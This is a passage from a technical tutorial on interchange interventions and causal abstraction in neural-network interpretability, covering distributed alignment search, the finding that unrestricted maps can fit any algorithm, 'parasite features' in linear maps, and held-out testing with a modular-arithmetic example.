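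Deletion also creates activations that the network may never produce normally. Deleting a circle for $c_1$ moves every input's activation to the centre, which doesn't correspond to any value of $c_1$. If the output is then wrong, it may only be because the later layers work badly on unfamiliar activations.

### Swapping in a value from another input

An interchange intervention avoids this by inserting a value that the network produced for another input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that researchers also call this activation patching. Suppose we want to know whether Model L uses $c_1$ at the output of block 1. The following is a worked prediction, not a published result:

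1. Run the network on the base input, $a = 40$ and $b = 30$. Here $c_1 = 11$ and the output is 6.
2. Run it on the source input, $a = 5$ and $b = 7$, for which $c_1 = 12$. Store the output of block 1.
3. Run the base input again and stop after block 1. Replace the part of the representation that is thought to hold $c_1$ with the same part from the source run. Leave everything else alone, including $b = 30$.
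4. Let blocks 2 and 3 finish and record the output.

If the replaced part holds $c_1$ and the later blocks use it, they should compute

$$c_2 = (12 + 30) \bmod 31 = 11, \qquad c = (11 + 30) \bmod 17 = 7.$$

Other hypotheses about what the swap replaced predict other outputs:

| What the swap replaces | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the later blocks use | 6 |
| $c_1$, with $b$ kept at 30 | 7 |
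| $a$, with $b$ kept at 30 | 16 |
| $b$, with $c_1$ kept at 11 | 8 |
| $(a - b) \bmod 59$, with $b$ kept at 30 | 5 |
| The whole representation | 9 |

A single swap can produce the predicted output by chance, so the test needs many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the fraction of pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the predicted output. For $c_1$, a swap that had no effect would score about 6%, because the predicted output sometimes equals the original one.

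The remaining problem is to find the part to replace. If $P$ projects onto a subspace of $k$ dimensions, the swap is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The later layers may not use the directions that a probe uses, so the usual method, distributed alignment search, learns the subspace from the swaps themselves. It rotates the activation space, swaps the first $k$ rotated coordinates and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights frozen, until the outputs match the predictions as often as possible. The researcher then computes the accuracy on new pairs. If $c_1$ is present at several input positions, the swap has to replace it at all of them.

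Even with a perfect score on Model L, block 2 might use $c_1$ only to recover $a$. The swap shows that the later blocks depend on $c_1$, but not what they do with it. Further swaps could test for $c_2$ after block 2. When the results of swaps match an algorithm's predictions for all its intermediate values, researchers call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network.

### Any network can match any algorithm

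A rotation is only one way to divide a representation into parts. One could apply any invertible map $\varphi$ to the activations, swap some coordinates of $\varphi(h)$ and apply $\varphi^{-1}$. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\varphi$ is unrestricted, one can match any network to any algorithm for the task. They make five assumptions:

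- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs have the same activations at any layer. For transformers with random weights, they prove that this is almost certain.
- At every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's steps, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

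For a single layer and the value $c_1$, the proof works roughly like this:

1. For the 3,481 activation vectors that real inputs produce, choose $\varphi$ so that every coordinate has a different value for every input. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input.
2. Assign the first coordinate to $c_1$. A swap combines the first coordinate of the source with the other coordinates of the base. If the two inputs differ, no real input produces this combination, so we are still free to decide which activations it stands for.
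3. The combination identifies both inputs, so it determines the output that the algorithm predicts, such as 7. Let $\varphi^{-1}$ send the combination to an unused activation vector from which the later layers output 7.
4. Do this for all $3{,}481 \times 3{,}480$ combinations, about 12 million, and extend $\varphi$ to an invertible map on the whole space.

Every swap now gives the predicted output, because $\varphi$ contains a table of the right answers. The later layers only need to be able to output each of the 17 possible numbers. The same construction would also appear to confirm that the layer holds $(a - b) \bmod 59$. This is the capacity problem of nonlinear probes, except that the map recovers two inputs instead of one and supplies the output instead of the target. Philosophers found a similar problem with the idea that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping makes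 their states correspond. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* recounts that "triviality arguments" convinced many of them that this condition was too easy to satisfy.

The theorem only guarantees that such a map exists, and a table of 12 million entries might be impossible to learn. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps, built from invertible neural networks, on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm they tested for has one intermediate value, whether the two names occur in the same order both times. With flexible maps, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange accuracy on test sentences, although they couldn't do the task. Rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully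 trained 410-million-parameter model. Flexible maps can also hide where in a network a value is. In a small network that compared pairs of vectors, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer with rotations but was almost perfect at every layer with a flexible map.

### Restricting the map

The simplest reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. The results on random networks support this, since rotations didn't produce the false perfect scores there. But this restriction assumes that the network represents the value linearly, which isn't always true. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps if there is reason to believe the assumption, and otherwise see no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. One could still report accuracy for maps of increasing complexity, as with probes.

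A follow-up from November 2026, with the same first author and a partly different team, shows that linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe how a map can join two unrelated directions. A simplified case takes two lines of algebra. Let $d$ be an activation that distinguishes the values of a feature but has no effect on the output, and let $s$ be one that controls the output but doesn't depend on the feature. Use the coordinates $z_1 = d$ and $z_2 = s - \alpha d$, and swap $z_1$. Converting back gives

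$$d' = d_{\text{source}}, \qquad s' = s_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(d_{\text{source}} - d_{\text{base}}).$$

The swap moves $s$ whenever the two inputs differ in the feature, and a large enough $\alpha$ changes the output. The map created this connection between the feature and the output, though it looks as if the network uses the feature. A rotation can't amplify the difference in $d$, but if $s$ is the same in both runs, swapping along an axis at 45° to both directions still moves $s$ by half that difference.

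In Pythia-1B, Sutter and colleagues found a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, though English grammar has no such rule. A more worrying case was addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where the hypothesised value was the carry from the ones digits. Inserting "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find the carry, but swaps succeeded once the map could also stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates. However, Sutter and colleagues found that carry and no-carry inputs differed along one diagonal of the plane formed by these two coordinates, while moving activations along the other diagonal changed the answer by 10.

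Deleting the plane reduced addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This doesn't show that Llama can add without the carry, for the reason Jiang gives, but it is good evidence that Llama doesn't need this plane. Sutter and colleagues add that models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. An earlier dispute concerned a special case, in which a swap uses directions that the later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues argued in 2024 that this isn't wrong in itself. *Parasite Features* objects to joining causally unrelated directions, but gives only sufficient conditions for being unrelated, not a full definition.

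A tighter restriction on $\varphi$ might help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. A similar limit on $\varphi$ and its inverse would rule out a large $\alpha$, but it would not rule out the 45° axis.

### Testing on unseen inputs

A map that has memorised answers should fail on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the flexible map's accuracy was low. So the perfect scores on random networks depended on the test names also appearing in the training sentences. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* likewise argues that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which maps to allow.

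For $c_1$, one could train the map on swaps whose source has one of 45 values of $c_1$, and test it on swaps with the other 14. If the layer holds $c_1$ on circles, a rotation that finds their planes will also work for the unseen values, whereas a map that has only memorised answers for the training values won't. But this test doesn't rule out a parasite feature. If the direction $d$ distinguishes new inputs as well as old ones, the false connection will also hold for the new inputs. The misleading maps in *Parasite Features* worked on held-out test inputs.

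To detect a parasite feature, one can compare the swapped activations with ordinary ones. When Sutter and colleagues examined ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. The modular sums allow a more exact comparison, because each combination of $c_1$ and $b$ occurs for exactly one input. After the swap in the example, $c_1$ is 12 and $b$ is 30, the values the network should have for $a = 41$ and $b = 30$. The swapped activations should therefore be close to those for this input, apart from any traces of the original $a$. If they are far away but the output is still 7, the map probably uses a different route to the answer. This comparison is only useful for restricted maps, since an unrestricted one could place every swapped vector next to the correct one.

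In Model E, one would search for $c_1$ at the output of each block using only rotations, then repeat the search for $(a-b) \bmod 59$ and on untrained networks. If rotations predict the outputs for unseen values of $c_1$ but fail in both comparisons, Model E very probably uses $c_1$. If they also fail for $c_1$, Model E may compute the answer without it, or may use it in a form that no rotation can isolate.
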